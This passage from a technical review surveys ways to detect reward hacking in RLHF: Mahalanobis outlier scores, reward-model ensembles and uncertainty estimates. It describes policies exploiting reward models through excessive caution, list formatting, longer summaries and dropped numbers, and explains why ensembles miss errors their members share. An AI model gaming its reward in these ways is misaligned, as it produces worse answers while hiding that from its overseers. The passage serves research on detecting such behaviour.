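Next, Miao and colleagues compute $s$ for many responses from the policy's starting model, and take the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response from these is

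$$D_M = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Suppose $s$ has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25. A response three units from the mean along the first coordinate has a squared distance of $9/4 = 2.25$, while a response three units away along the second has a squared distance of $9/0.25 = 36$. If ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, so about 32% of them would be at least as far out as the first response, but only about one in 66 million would be at least as far out as the second. Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier when less than 1% of ordinary responses would be at least as far out.

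They tested the method with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled which of the trained policies' responses exploited the reward model, using criteria such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The responses labelled as exploiting it were much further from the mean than normal ones. When policies trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so a developer could use this share to decide when to stop training.

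Subtracting the distance from the reward during training also helped. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from a Llama 2 7B policy trained this way, called a tie, or preferred the alternative.

| Alternative | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 29.3% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 27.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% / 24.1% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 41.1% / 16.1% |
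| Average of several reward models | 50.9% / 35.5% / 13.6% | 57.2% / 32.3% / 10.5% |
| Bottleneck, no penalty | 28.2% / 47.6% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 44.5% / 16.3% |
| Bottleneck, KL penalty | 57.0% / 30.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 45.8% / 24.2% |

The distance penalty adds little to the bottleneck on helpfulness but matters more on harmlessness. On harmlessness with Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the bottleneck without any penalty lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty (29.7% wins, 37.8% losses), while the version with the distance penalty won (33.9% wins, 27.1% losses).

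Miao and colleagues also report that policies trained with the distance penalty produce few outliers. This is weak evidence of better responses, because training minimised the same distance that defines an outlier. The 1% threshold is also inexact, because the researchers discard the most unusual reference responses before the test to make the rest look more normally distributed. This would make legitimate but rare responses more likely to count as outliers.

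This method, too, has only been tested on realistic exploits. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits. Researchers would therefore have to retrain the reward models to use the method in the one-word studies, and retraining might change the preferences they wanted to measure.

### Disagreement among several reward models

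The oldest of the three approaches trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models at a time. Their formulas included the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

These ensembles and a single reward model each picked the best of several Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The single model's picks won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members came from different pretraining runs. Both ensemble figures use the plain mean of the members' scores, which usually did about as well as any other formula. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, and penalising disagreement added little.

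Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all five reward models in the ensemble shared. The share of assistant answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Degenerate responses are often far from the training data, so ensembles may underestimate their uncertainty about them.

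Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit in mathematical form. Suppose that reward model $j$ out of $J$ makes an error $e_j = c + d_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $d_j$ are independent, with equal variance. The variance of the average error and the expected disagreement (the mean squared distance of the scores from their average) are then

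$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(d)$$

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reflect their common error $c$, and adding more models doesn't reduce that error. If the models' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $J$ reward models are equivalent to only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.8$, five models are equivalent to 1.19 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.25.

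No formula for combining reward model scores can detect an error that all the models share. If all five reward models score a list two points above the same content in prose, the list may be two points better, or all five may share a two-point error. The scores would be the same in both cases. Only an outside measure of quality could distinguish them, and noise in that measure would also look like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent noise, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. If the reward models' errors are computed separately against each measure, the covariance between the two sets of errors excludes the noise from both measures.

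*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching result for policies. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the ensemble's average reward, which is the wrong policy if the reward models share a bias.

Reward models inherit some biases from their base models, so reward models built on different base models should make less similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average log-probability of "Yes" from four judges as the reward, with the judges built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but the policy still collapsed late in training, so averaging across model families can fail. The experiment doesn't show whether disagreement among the judges would have given a warning, because the reward didn't use it.

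### When unfamiliar does not mean misjudged

All three approaches treat unfamiliarity as a sign of error. In their theoretical argument, Yu and colleagues assume that the reward model is exactly right along familiar directions and wrong only along unfamiliar ones. Under that assumption, caution provably beats ordinary best-of-$n$ selection. But ordinary selection still improves with more samples in this setting, only more slowly, so the theory does not capture the decline that motivated the method.

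Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts response quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and compared their disagreement with the scores of a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, where disagreement was almost useless for identifying better answers, and −0.70 on out-of-distribution responses.

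The second figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers had produced those responses to score high with the first reward model and low with the second. When the first score is always high, strong disagreement just means a low second score, and the second reward model had learned from the gold model's preferences. The correlation may therefore show that the second model gave low scores to responses the first overrated, which wouldn't happen if both made the same mistake.

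Familiar answers can be wrong. When Yu and colleagues picked the most familiar of 512 answers to each MATH-500 problem, 88% of the picks were incorrect. A good answer can also look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues note that many GSM8K answers contain the right number but lack the required format, and the penalty tends to filter them out.

A third case is random nonsense, which is about as unfamiliar as text can be. The reward models in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* still nearly always ranked it correctly below real answers, but how they rank two random strings against each other means nothing. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity can't show which of these comparisons to trust.

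### Marking which degenerate responses are informative

A detector could mark which degenerate responses are close enough to the training data for their scores to be meaningful, which would be more useful than lowering the scores. In an exhaustive token search, for example, it might keep "freedom" and "love" and set aside ".assertFalse".

One of the methods in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, suits this purpose well. It treats the weights of the linear head as uncertain and asks how tightly the training pairs constrain them. With $h$ for the hidden state of a response, as before,

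$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (h_w - h_l)(h_w - h_l)^\top + aI, \qquad u = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}$$

where $a$ is a small constant. The uncertainty is large when $h$ points in a direction along which few training pairs differed.

For a one-word test, the uncertainty of the gap between two scores matters more than that of a single score. The same approximation gives the gap's uncertainty if $h_{\text{freedom}} - h_{\text{love}}$ replaces $h$. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, $a = 1$, and there are 100 training pairs, each differing by 1 in the second coordinate and not at all in the first. Let "freedom" be at (3, 1) and "love" at (3, 0). Each score has an uncertainty of about 3.0, but the gap has an uncertainty of only 0.1, because the poorly constrained first coordinate is the same for both words and cancels. A detector that assessed each response separately would reject both words,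 even though the training data constrains their order well.

Nobody seems to have used a detector this way. *RewardUQ* tests its methods only on the ordinary answer pairs in RewardBench. No method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the starting model mattered most. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a newer alternative in which a single reward model predicts a range of plausible scores, and training gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. The guarantee that the true reward falls within the range assumes that new responses resemble the ones used for calibration, and degenerate responses don't.

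The closest existing work, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), trains a process reward model to judge unfinished answers. For each partial solution, the training data records how many of several sampled continuations succeed. The model predicts a Beta distribution over the chance of success, whose mean $\mu$ is the reward and whose concentration $\kappa$ indicates how reliable that reward is. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. Two partial solutions might both score 0.7 but have standard deviations of 0.14 ($\kappa = 9$) and 0.05 ($\kappa = 99$). A developer could wait for more text before acting on the less certain score.

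To validate a detector for one-word tests, researchers could sort pairs of words by how uncertain the gap between their scores is, then check whether the low-uncertainty pairs predict the order of full answers better than the rest. The detector might fail by treating every one-word response as unfamiliar because it is short. It would also need to be very accurate, because most of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens are senseless as answers. Wrongly keeping 1% of those would leave more than a thousand, possibly outnumbering the real answers.

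Even low uncertainty would show only that the training data constrains the preference for one word over another. The formula treats the hidden states as fixed and correct, so it can't show whether the reward model represents the word "freedom" and an essay in praise of freedom similarly.
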